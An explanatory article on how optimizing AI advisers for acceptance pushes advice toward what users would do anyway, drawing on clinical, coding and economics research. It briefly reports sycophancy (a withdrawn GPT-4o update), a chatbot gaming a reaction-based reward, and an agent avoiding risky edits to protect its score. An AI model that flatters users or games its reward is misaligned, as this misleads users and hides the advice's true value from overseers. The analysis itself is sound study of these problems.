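# Optimizing AI systems for user acceptance and the drift toward conformist advice

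## What does it mean to optimize an AI adviser for acceptance?

AI advisers are AI systems whose output a person can accept or reject, such as treatment recommenders, content feeds, code completion tools and chatbots. Developers often judge them by their acceptance rate, the share of suggestions shown that users accept. Some also use this rate to train the systems or to choose between versions. That tends to make the advice more welcome, but it may also make the advice less useful, since the suggestions people accept most readily could be the ones they would have acted on anyway.

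*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimizing for acceptance could go wrong in a clinic. A 67-year-old has heart failure, and guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization for heart failure by about 26%. An AI system suggests that the primary care doctor start the drug. In the paper's hypothetical figures, 35 out of 50 doctors override (reject or replace) the suggestion. They refer the patient to a cardiologist because they doubt their own skill in starting the drug, not because they dispute the evidence. A naive learning system counts each override as evidence against the drug, concludes that the recommendation is poor and stops making it. Doctors can't accept a suggestion they no longer see, so the system never receives the data that would expose its mistake. Singh and colleagues call this effect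 suppression bias.

The referral in this story is the default action, or what the user would have done without the advice. The value added by advice is how much better the outcome is than it would have been under the default action. If the system had recommended referral, most of the doctors would have agreed, but its advice would have added no value. Conformist drift is a gradual shift of advice toward the user's default action or the prevailing practice, caused by optimizing for acceptance.

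Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, put the relation into a formula. They start from a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The baseline policy π_base describes what the decision maker does now (in medicine, the current standard of care), π_alg is the policy the algorithm recommends, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the person follows the recommendation. What actually happens is a mixture:

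π_eff = θ·π_alg + (1 − θ)·π_base

If the algorithm recommends exactly the baseline, π_eff equals π_base for every θ. Adherence can then be perfect even though the algorithm adds no value.

### What counts as acceptance

Developers can't observe agreement directly, so they log a sign of it, which in a code editor is usually a keypress. The keypress shows that the programmer accepted the text, but not whether they had thought about it yet. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), programmers using the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot accepted about a third of suggestions on average, but 98% of those that appeared while they were putting off thinking until later.

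Counting only the edits that users keep is a stricter test than counting those they accept. Users of a completion service for the automation language Ansible initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, according to *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024). The figure fell to 49.1% after excluding suggestions that users later deleted or heavily rewrote. Even an edit that users keep may be wrong, or may be what the programmer was about to type. This measure also misses edits that the system never attempts. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that their coding agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it did not write could not lower its score.

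Click-through rates can overstate a recommendation's influence, because users may click through to products they would have visited anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) looked for Amazon products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them stayed flat. They could then attribute any extra clicks on those recommendations to the recommendations themselves. Across more than 4,000 such products, they estimated that at least 75% of the click-throughs would likely have happened without the recommendation. By that estimate, the click-through rate overstates influence at least fourfold, which makes it a poor guide to the value recommendations add. The browsing data date from 2013 and 2014 and cover one kind of recommendation on one site, so the percentage may not apply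 elsewhere.

In hospitals, the record of acceptance is whether the doctor places the order. The record of an override doesn't include the reason for it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may have been a duplicate, badly timed or not specific enough, or the clinician may have had a sound reason to do something else. An accepted recommendation can be just as hard to interpret. One of Singh and colleagues' hypothetical clinicians accepts 95% of the system's recommendations, so her acceptance gives almost no information about the drug.

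A thumbs-up or a heart records that somebody liked a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The reactions cluster in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the AI, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. The signal therefore leaves out the opinions of nearly everyone else and doesn't measure whether the reply was true.

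Unlike all of these measures, agreement with experts can be measured without any response from users. Concordance is the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches what human experts chose, regardless of the outcome. If a system and a panel of specialists choose the same second-rate treatment every time, concordance is 100%. When they disagree, concordance doesn't show who was right.

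### Where the signal acts

Any of these signals can serve as a reward in training, a filter on what users see, or the metric a company uses to pick a version or a customer uses to pick a product.

Training on acceptance usually means reinforcement learning. The system tries out different outputs, each output earns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-reward outputs become more likely. The policy here is the rule by which the system chooses its outputs. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a worked example from Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit. Say that an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

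0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

and the policy does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size, among other things. In the simple version p is the only thing that matters, and whether the code is any good counts only as far as it affects p.

A chatbot's reward usually comes from a second model that predicts how people would judge its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train this reward model on judgments they have collected from people. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer uses the scores to update the chatbot's weights (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Han and colleagues trained one of their reward models on reactions from ordinary users instead of judgments from paid annotators. It estimates the probability that a reply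 will receive a Love reaction.

A filter predicts which of an adviser's suggestions people will accept, without changing the adviser itself. In 2022 a programmer found that GitHub Copilot computed a score from 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score predicts acceptance, though GitHub's target is unknown. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a chatbot that also used a filter, generating several replies to each message and showing the user only the one with the highest predicted engagement.

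The best-documented filter comes from a New York hospital system. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, trained a model to predict whether a clinician would respond to a reminder about the shingles vaccine, and hid the reminders with low scores. In a six-week pilot, with the filter on in alternate weeks, it hid about 44% of them. Clinicians ordered an average of 326 vaccines a week with the filter on and 331 with it off, a difference that chance could easily explain. So most of the hidden reminders probably would not have led to an order, though three filtered weeks are too few to rule out a small drop in orders. The study also could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the reminders it hid. Such filters were rare in hospitals a few years ago. Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024),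 in *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, searched the literature up to May 2023 and found ten studies, only two of which had put their alerts into practice.

Finally, selection works on finished systems. Companies usually select with A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare what the users do. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company tuned the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and it now ships new models only when such tests confirm an improvement, with acceptance still among the measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company released an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because trial users responded well, then withdrew it days later because it was too eager to please. Buyers select too. A hospital,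 for example, might choose the treatment recommender that agreed most often with its own specialists. If several versions happen to differ in boldness and users accept the most timid one most often, choosing the most accepted version each time produces conformist drift even though nobody trained on acceptance.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people start using it to control something. For an AI adviser, the regularity is that accepted suggestions are generally better than rejected ones. This may well hold among the suggestions a system makes today and stop holding once developers optimize the system for acceptance.

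*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI systems that are part of the world they act on, lists four ways a proxy can fail. In the *regressional* case, the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top-scoring suggestions owe some of their score to something else, such as familiarity. In the *extremal* case, strong optimization produces outputs unlike those for which the proxy and the goal were correlated. In the *causal* case, the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't produce the goal, so raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. In the *adversarial* case, someone with different aims games the measure. Han and colleagues saw what looks like an extremal failure when their model, optimized too strongly for Love reactions, began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

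How bad this gets depends on the case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy between the two, and models optimization as considering only cases where M exceeds a rising threshold. Sometimes M stays informative about G as the threshold rises, and the expected value of G climbs to its maximum. At the other extreme, it falls toward its minimum. If M is acceptance and G is value added, the outcome depends on whether the suggestions with the highest acceptance are the most helpful ones or the ones that change nothing.

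### Why developers use it anyway

Acceptance is cheap, fast and plentiful. Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers need only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. No paid annotator works at that speed, and patient outcomes can take months. There was also early evidence in its favor. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared usage data from GitHub Copilot with a survey of its users, and found to its authors' surprise that acceptance rate tracked reported productivity better than measures of how much accepted code persisted. (That is productivity as developers perceived it, which isn't quite the same as better software.)

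A second reason is that rejected advice usually helps nobody. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. They also prove that a plan that assumes full compliance can do far worse than current practice when people follow only parts of it. Rejected advice can sometimes help, as when a programmer rejects a completion with the wrong arguments but gets from it the name of the function they were trying to remember (*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, 2024). But frequent unwanted suggestions interrupt people and teach them to ignore the rest.

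A concession to the user is therefore not always conformist drift. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* (2020) distinguishes goal-directed from adoption-directed advice, and giving up some quality to gain adoption can be the right choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser has three possible suggestions. The boldest improves the outcome by 10 points, but only one user in five follows it, so the average gain is 2. A milder one improves the outcome by 3 points and four in five follow it, so the average gain is 2.4. The third repeats the default action, which everyone accepts, and the gain is 0. An adviser that maximizes the average outcome picks the mild suggestion, while one that maximizes acceptance picks the default. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend roughly the first approach. They adjust advice to the expected level of adherence in order to improve results, and explicitly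 not to raise adherence for its own sake.

### Two kinds of conformity

"What users would have done anyway" can mean two things, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the other.

Advice conforms to the individual user when it moves toward what that person already thinks or does. A programmer interviewed for *Grounded Copilot* (2022) said they were more likely to trust a suggestion the closer it came to their own mental image. Another immediately rejected a loop because they strongly preferred recursion. An adviser that can see a user's history, or the code or conversation so far, has the information to cater to such tastes. The shingles filter similarly used each clinician's own record to decide which reminders to hide.

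Advice conforms to prevailing practice when it moves toward what most people in the field do. This happens when a system learns from the pooled responses of many users without telling them apart, or when developers tune it to agree with experts. For someone with unusual habits, such advice pushes toward the norm and may change their behavior a good deal, perhaps for the better, while advice that only mirrors the individual reinforces their existing habits.

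In the heart-failure example, fifteen of the fifty doctors accept the drug. A system that conformed to each doctor would keep suggesting it to those fifteen, whereas the naive system, which pools the votes, stops suggesting it to any of the fifty.

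## Why would advice that users accept tend to be advice that changes little?

Some simple algebra separates how welcome a piece of advice is from how much it helps. Let d be the default action and a the action the adviser suggests. Let p(a) be the probability that the user accepts the suggestion, and let u measure how good an action's outcome is. A user who accepts gains u(a) − u(d). A user who rejects the suggestion does d and gains nothing. The expected value added is therefore

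V(a) = p(a) · [u(a) − u(d)]

If the adviser suggests d itself, the bracket is zero. But users have the least reason to reject d, because it requires no new skill or change of plan.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off:

| Advice | Probability of acceptance | Gain if followed | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the default | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change | 0.70 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Larger change | 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 |
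| Radical change | 0.10 | 9 | 0.9 |

Suppose an adviser can repeat the user's default or propose a small, larger or radical change. If it maximizes acceptance, it repeats the default and adds nothing. If it maximizes the gain assuming users follow the advice, it proposes the radical change, which nine users in ten reject. If it maximizes expected gain, as methods of adherence-aware optimization try to do, it proposes the larger change, even though most users reject that too. Forbidding the adviser to repeat the default would only partly solve the problem, because an adviser that maximizes acceptance would then propose the smallest change allowed.

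The pattern holds beyond these particular numbers. Let x be how far the advice departs from the default, with acceptance p(x) falling as x grows, and let g(x) be the gain if the advice is followed, with g(0) = 0. The expected value is p(x)g(x), and its slope is p′(x)g(x) + p(x)g′(x). At x = 0 the first term vanishes, leaving p(0)g′(0), which is positive whenever a small change in the right direction helps. A small departure from the default therefore raises expected value even though it lowers acceptance, but an adviser that maximizes acceptance stays at the default.

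The argument assumes that the adviser knows of something better than the default, and that users are less likely to accept advice the further it is from what they already think. If the adviser knows of nothing better, it should repeat the default, and optimizing for acceptance does no harm. Psychologists have tested the second assumption.

### Does acceptance fall with distance?

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw somebody else's estimate and could revise their own. They earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. Yaniv measured how far they moved toward it:

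weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and 1 means the student adopted it completely. In the first study, 30 students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27. Their advisers were about as accurate as they were, and Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

Two further studies varied the distance. In one, 48 students saw estimates that were on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their own. The better-informed half gave these estimates weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. In the other, a computer generated advice about 18, 43 or 72 years away from the initial estimates of 76 students. The weights were 0.31, 0.28 and 0.23 in the better-informed half and 0.38, 0.34 and 0.30 in the rest. In both studies, students gave less weight to more distant advice, but the decline was gradual.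 Quadrupling the distance in the second study reduced the weight by only about a quarter.

*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) argues that three distance bands are too coarse to show how the weight of advice changes with distance. In the first of its six experiments, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals and received advice that differed from their own figures by 5% to 75%. As the difference grew, the weight they gave the advice rose steeply and then slowly declined. When the advice was closest, students kept their original figure about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. A second experiment, on the calorie content of foods, showed the same pattern.

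Users can readily accept advice very close to their own view even though such advice gets a low measured weight, because weight measures movement and a person who already agrees has nowhere to move. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula divides by zero. But someone who sees their own view repeated can still click "accept", and the click will be logged as a success. The user gains extra confidence, which is useful only if they were right.

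Schultze and colleagues also found that people moved further in absolute terms when the advice was further from their own estimates. Yaniv's last study shows the same pattern. Multiplying the weight that the better-informed students gave the advice by its distance gives shifts of roughly 5, 12 and 17 years as the advice became more distant. An adviser scored on the share of its advice that people adopt would therefore stay close to their existing views, while one scored on how much it changes their minds would give advice far from those views. Neither score measures whether the change was an improvement.

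These experiments measure opinions about numbers, so people can follow advice partway, whereas a doctor advised to start a drug must either start it or not. How steeply yes-or-no acceptance falls as advice moves further from a person's initial opinion will vary by setting, and the table's fall from 0.95 to 0.10 is much steeper than anything in these data.

### Pandering by an adviser who means well

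An adviser can distort its advice even without being rewarded for acceptance. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who wants nearly the same thing as the person being advised. A decision-maker can choose one of two projects or an outside option, such as funding neither. The adviser knows what each project is worth, while the decision-maker knows only how likely each possible value is. Both benefit equally from whichever project goes ahead, but the outside option is worth something only to the decision-maker.

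In the paper's example, project one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and project two is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Suppose the outside option is worth 5.25.

Suppose first that the adviser always names the better project. If the adviser names project one, it must be worth 7, and the decision-maker accepts. If the adviser names project two, project one must be worth 1, and project two is worth either 4 or 6, which averages 5. That is less than 5.25, so the decision-maker refuses.

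The adviser can foresee this refusal. When project one is worth only 1, honestly recommending project two earns the adviser nothing, while recommending project one earns 1. So the adviser has a reason to recommend the worse project instead of giving honest advice.

In the compromise that replaces it, the adviser still recommends project two when it is worth 6. When project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, the adviser recommends project one 40% of the time. Project two is then recommended less often in its weaker cases, which raises its average value when recommended to 5.25. At that value, the decision-maker is indifferent between accepting and rejecting project two, and accepts it a quarter of the time. The adviser who sees values of 1 and 4 is then also indifferent between recommending the two projects, because a quarter of 4 is 1. The decision-maker always accepts project one,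 because it is still worth 6 on average when recommended.

Pandering hurts both sides. If project one is worth 1 and project two is worth 4, and the adviser recommends project one, both get 1 instead of 4. The decision-maker's average result is 5.7, compared with 6 if the adviser were honest and the decision-maker always accepted the recommendation. A better outside option makes things worse, because the adviser has to pander more to get project two accepted at all. Once that option is worth more than 5.5, the decision-maker ignores the adviser and always takes the outside option.

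In general, the adviser recommends project one when q₁b₁ > q₂b₂, where qᵢ is the probability that the decision-maker accepts project i and bᵢ is the project's value. This is close to comparing expected value added, but it doesn't subtract u(d) because the adviser ignores what the decision-maker gives up. An AI adviser trained purely on acceptance would also ignore b and recommend whichever project has the higher q.

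Pandering in this model is a drift toward the alternative that is easiest to sell, not toward the default action. The adviser gains nothing from the outside option and never recommends it. The easiest alternative to sell need not be the one with the higher average value. Project one is worth 4 on average and project two is worth 5, but a recommendation of project one is better news. For an AI adviser, the likely counterpart is a bias toward well-known options with a good reputation, which is closer to conforming to prevailing practice than to copying an individual user's habits.

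In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested a simplified version of the game in the laboratory. When decision-makers were known to lean toward one action, experts recommended that action significantly more often, even though they earned the same from either one. The decision-makers partly anticipated this and were more likely to discount a recommendation for the favored action than when they leaned toward neither. Pandering is therefore less effective at gaining acceptance from people who expect it.

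### Yes men

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) attributes conformity to a different cause, the way a firm evaluates its workers. The economist Robin Hanson explains the mechanism in a blog post, *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know a quantity X and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can work to get a better estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value of X, the boss can only check the employee's report against the boss's own estimate, and so pays more when the two are close.

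This works while the employee knows nothing about the boss's opinion, because their best guess at that opinion is then their best guess at X, which they improve by studying X. Once the employee can learn what the boss thinks, they benefit from studying the boss. Their report then moves toward the estimate the boss already had. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because workers would then have no reason to shade their reports.

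Che and colleagues stress that the two theories are distinct. In their model, the adviser cares about the project and slants the recommendation to win over a skeptic, whereas Prendergast's worker slants the report because the firm pays for agreement with the boss. Training an AI system on acceptance, or tuning it for concordance with experts, looks more like Prendergast's case, since the user's or expert's judgment becomes the standard of quality. An AI adviser can also often tell what the user thinks from the conversation or the code so far.

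Hanson points out that the model fits real bosses poorly. A boss who wanted honest effort would hide their own opinion until the last moment, yet bosses of yes men usually make their views plain. Hanson suspects that such bosses want the agreement itself, because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) notes that people seeking advice also sometimes reveal their preliminary conclusion when they ask, which undermines the independent judgment that makes advice most likely to improve accuracy.

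Economists have also disputed how general the result is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a suitably designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report honestly. If they are right, rewards lead to conformity only when they are badly designed. Cummins and Nyman (2013) find that competition can make the problem worse. In their model, employees rewarded by rank in a tournament can agree too much with preconceived notions, and individual contracts reduce this effect. Choosing the most accepted of several versions of a product is also a tournament, although the versions, unlike employees, don't act strategically.

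### Human advisers who shift toward their advisees

The theories predict conformity under particular incentives. *Do we advise as one likes?* (Luo, Zhang and Pan, 2025) tested for it in 346 people across four experiments. Participants believed they were advising another person in an investment game. For each property, they saw a price, advised whether the real price was higher or lower, and recommended a bet of up to 60. They first did this without seeing the advisee's opinion, then saw the same properties again with that opinion and could change their advice. The advisee was fictitious, and the researchers had generated the opinions so that half of those shown contradicted the participant's original judgment.

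The 73 participants in the first experiment moved their advice toward the advisee's opinion, shrinking the average gap between the two by 12.6 points on a scale from −60 to 60. Some of this was sensible, since another person's view is evidence, and advisers gave way more often to advisees who were right. But they also gave way to advisees who were wrong, which meant abandoning a correct answer, since there were only two to choose from. When the advisee was wrong, the odds that an adviser reversed their judgment were nearly four times as high if the advisee had disagreed with them as if the advisee had agreed.

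These participants thought that the advisee's rating would set their bonus, so they may have had a financial reason to flatter. In the second experiment, 62 people were paid for accuracy instead. The shift got smaller but didn't disappear. The gap shrank by 8.1 points, and the odds of reversing in favor of a mistaken advisee were still more than twice as high. Participants then advised a third time, again without seeing any opinions. Those who believed they had a new advisee dropped more of their earlier concessions than those who expected the same one. This suggests that they had partly been accommodating a particular person, not just changing their minds.

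The other two experiments come closest to optimizing for acceptance. After each piece of advice, participants learned whether the advisee had accepted it. They knew that acceptance earned them no money and did not indicate whether the advice was accurate. In the third experiment, with 111 participants, the advisee accepted 70% of the advice that agreed with them and 30% of the advice that didn't in one phase, and reversed those rates in another. Participants agreed with the advisee less in the phase when the advisee accepted more of the disagreeing advice, but the difference was small, and only 67 of the 111 moved in that direction. In the fourth experiment, the advisee rejected most advice, and the 100 participants showed no significant shift.

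Luo and colleagues also fitted mathematical models to the choices. In both experiments, the best fit was a reinforcement learning model in which each acceptance raises the value an adviser places on that kind of advice and each rejection lowers it. When advisers had agreed with the advisee, they learned more from acceptance than from rejection. Luo and colleagues suggest that people pick up the habit of agreeing from a lifetime of such feedback.

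That is plausible, but the experiments support it only weakly. The strongest conformity appeared in the first two, where participants received no feedback on whether their advice was accepted. The third experiment is more useful because it showed that advisers disagreed slightly more when the advisee rewarded disagreement. So learning from acceptance moves advice toward whatever users accept, and the result is conformist only if users prefer to hear their own view. The participants were also students judging properties they knew little about, and experts may conform less.

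### When the argument fails

Users may be able to recognize better advice. In Yaniv's last study, half of the computer's estimates pointed toward the true date and half pointed away from it, and the students weren't told which were which. The better-informed half of the students still gave more weight to the helpful estimates (0.33, 0.33 and 0.27 from near to far) than to the misleading ones (0.29, 0.23 and 0.18). Helpful advice 72 years away got almost as much weight as misleading advice 18 years away. If users can do this well enough, acceptance rises with quality and the pull of the default weakens. In the model of Che and colleagues, pandering disappears if the decision-maker can see a project's value once the adviser has recommended it.

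Acceptance would be an imperfect target even if users recognized and accepted every real improvement and rejected everything else. They would accept a gain of 2 as readily as a gain of 9, so maximizing acceptance would give the adviser no reason to prefer the larger gain.

The argument also weakens where users have no view of their own. The less-informed students in Yaniv's second study gave weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49 to near, middle and far advice. These show no clear decline with distance, perhaps because the students felt that even distant advice could help them. In the third study their weights did decline with distance, so the evidence is mixed. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel theorize in *Exploiting the wisdom of others* that people would use advice better if they suspended their own judgment. But users with no opinion may still have a default action that competes with the advice. A doctor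 who knows nothing about a drug, for example, can still refer the patient.

Finally, users may find out how the advice turned out. The yes-man problem depends on nobody learning the true value of X. Once the boss can check it, the worker benefits from being right. Block (2001) makes a version of this objection in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, arguing that firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the problem should be worst in government, which faces no market penalty for it. This assumes that losses appear soon and clearly enough for someone to trace them to bad advice. Repeated contact alone doesn't help. In the third experiment by Luo and colleagues, participants advised the same person dozens of times but learned only whether that person accepted the advice.

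### Withholding and persuading

An adviser can raise its acceptance rate by conforming to the user, but also by withholding the suggestions that users tend to reject. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system makes 60 easy suggestions and 40 hard ones. Users accept 90% of the easy suggestions, and each accepted one yields a gain of 1. They accept 30% of the hard ones, and each accepted one yields a gain of 5. Users therefore accept 54 easy suggestions and 12 hard ones, for an acceptance rate of 66% and a total gain of 114. If the system stops making the hard suggestions and leaves the easy ones unchanged, the acceptance rate rises to 90% and the total gain falls to 54.

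Withholding hard suggestions can help if they were mistaken or had taught users to ignore everything else. It can also make the remaining advice more credible. In *Pandering to Persuade*, the decision-maker would never accept a recommendation of project two if the adviser didn't hold some of those recommendations back. But the acceptance rate rises whether the withheld suggestions were bad or merely difficult.

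The third route is persuasion, which leaves the advice as it is and makes people more willing to follow it. Small changes in presentation can be enough. *New article in OBHDP (May 28th, 2024)*, a newsletter from an organizational behavior journal, summarizes six experiments by Maxim Milyavsky and Yaniv Gvili in which people gave the same information more weight when it was labeled "advice" rather than "opinion". Advisers can also persuade people by expressing confidence. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisers expressed too much confidence when clients ignored them and too little once clients trusted them.

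Persuasion can work against conformity. Gangadharan, Maitra and colleagues (2025), in *Do Advisors' Status and Identity Shape Adherence to Advice?*, ran an experiment with more than 3,000 farmers in India. The farmers were more likely to follow advice from people of high status or from their own group, even when the advice went against prevailing norms. Such advisers can propose a larger change and still have it accepted.

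In the formula, conforming raises p(a) by shrinking the gain, while persuading raises p(a) without changing the gain. Persuasion therefore makes good advice do more good and bad advice do more harm. Which route a system takes depends partly on what its developers let it change. A filter that only decides whether to show a suggestion can withhold it but can't rewrite it. A chatbot chooses both what to recommend and how to present it, so it can take any of the three routes.

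## How well does acceptance track the quality of advice?

Acceptance can measure the quality of advice only if users accept good suggestions more often than bad ones. Suppose that a share q of an adviser's suggestions is good, and that users accept a fraction s of the good suggestions and a fraction f of the bad ones. The acceptance rate is then

A = q·s + (1 − q)·f

When the share of good suggestions, q, rises, the acceptance rate, A, rises by s − f times as much, where s and f are the rates at which users accept good and bad suggestions. If users judged perfectly, s − f would be 1 and A would equal q. If they accept good and bad suggestions equally often, s − f is 0 and A does not indicate quality. But A also rises when bad suggestions become more convincing, because f rises. To estimate s and f, researchers need an independent way to establish which suggestions were good, which is often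 difficult.

### When users are right to refuse

The best argument for trusting users' responses is that users often know things the system doesn't. For example, prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these alerts and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked the records to judge whether the overrides were clinically justified. Many were, for reasons such as the patient having taken the drug before without trouble, the allergy on file being wrong, or the doctor planning to monitor the patient.

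| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that reviewers found appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Poor kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |

(The ranges are those that Poly and colleagues give in their text. One study in their own table has only 12% for kidney alerts.)

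The low acceptance rate for allergy alerts is a useful signal to developers, since most of the refusals were justified. The other rows are harder to interpret. In two of the intensive-care studies, clinicians overrode about 87% and 92% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers found none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. Differences in the alerts or in the reviewers' strictness may explain some of that gap, but no one could have predicted it from the override rates.

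The reviewers judged the overrides against guidelines and patient records, not patient outcomes. Five of the studies also looked at harm, and all five reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides. A bigger limitation is that the appropriateness figures cover only overrides. They don't measure how often an acceptance was wrong, so they can't be used to estimate s − f.

One study in the review shows how much the acceptance rate can depend on the user. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined 4,120 alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them. Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. The researchers compared the 25 heaviest overriders, who rejected 95.0% of their alerts, with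 ten others who rejected 78.9%. The second group accepted about four times as large a share of its alerts, but the share of its overrides judged appropriate was only slightly higher (31.6%, against 28.4% for the heaviest overriders).

The same data give some support to the idea that refusals are most valuable when the user has extra information. Reviewers judged 72 of 201 overrides appropriate when prescribers were renewing a drug the patient already took, but only 2 of 43 when the drug was new and there was no such history. Even on renewals, they judged most overrides inappropriate. Prescribers' usual reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past, and reviewers agreed with the override in only about a third of those cases.

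### What an acceptance meant in intensive care

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system was trained on the records of 18,143 patients and advises on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each clinician thought aloud while choosing treatments for four patients from hospital records, the first without the AI and the other three with it. The researchers picked cases where the AI's advice differed from what doctors usually did, and nobody knows which choice was better for these patients.

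Clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't. So most of the choices a log would record as acceptance would probably have been the same without the recommendation, although the baseline is rough because it comes from 24 unaided decisions.

The recordings show how clinicians' decisions came to match the AI's advice. Seven of the clinicians ignored the AI, so any match meant only that it had recommended the plan they already had. At most, it made them feel better about that plan. Twelve negotiated, the most common response. They took the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, changed the dose, or delayed part of the treatment to see how the patient responded. Whether this counts as acceptance depends on how closely a decision must follow the advice to be logged as a match.

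The three clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' "Consider" group either followed a recommendation completely or made the decision themselves. They followed it when they were unsure, which is when they were least able to tell whether the AI was right. The remaining two clinicians trusted the AI enough to accept at least part of its advice every time, often because they saw it as based on objective data. Their acceptances reflect their opinion of the system and are very little evidence of whether a particular recommendation was good. The researchers judged that the AI had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions in which clinicians saw its advice, and that it led the clinician to follow it completely in 12.

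Some clinicians had good reasons for rejecting the advice. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient, for instance by raising the patient's legs to test whether more fluid would help, or by using ultrasound. The AI had no access to that kind of evidence, and neither did the clinicians in this study, who worked from a screen. But eight also said they expected the AI to repeat the treatment guidelines, and one said a recommendation was of no use if it didn't fit their personal practice. A developer who used these rejections to measure the quality of the advice would partly be measuring how closely it resembled what doctors already do.

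### Perceived and measured benefit

Programmers would seem better placed to judge, since they can run the code. The most favorable evidence for acceptance comes from this field, where GitHub Copilot users' acceptance rates correlate with how productive they feel. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, which drew on 2,047 survey responses, found a correlation of 0.24, the highest of any measure.

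The correlation of 0.24 between acceptance and perceived productivity is real but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation. It was also only slightly higher than the correlation of 0.23 for the share of suggestions that users accepted and left mostly unchanged for 30 seconds. Measures of what fraction of *accepted* suggestions survived did badly, and the fraction left untouched for ten minutes had a correlation of about zero with perceived productivity. One plausible reason, suggested in the paper, is that a rough template can be more useful than a perfect line that saves only a few keystrokes.

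The correlation is also across users, not suggestions. People who accept more of Copilot's suggestions tend to feel more productive, but it doesn't follow that the suggestions accepted most often are the most useful. The paper warns against optimizing for acceptance alone. For example, if Copilot cut each suggestion in half and showed the halves one after the other, one acceptance would become two with no benefit to the programmer.

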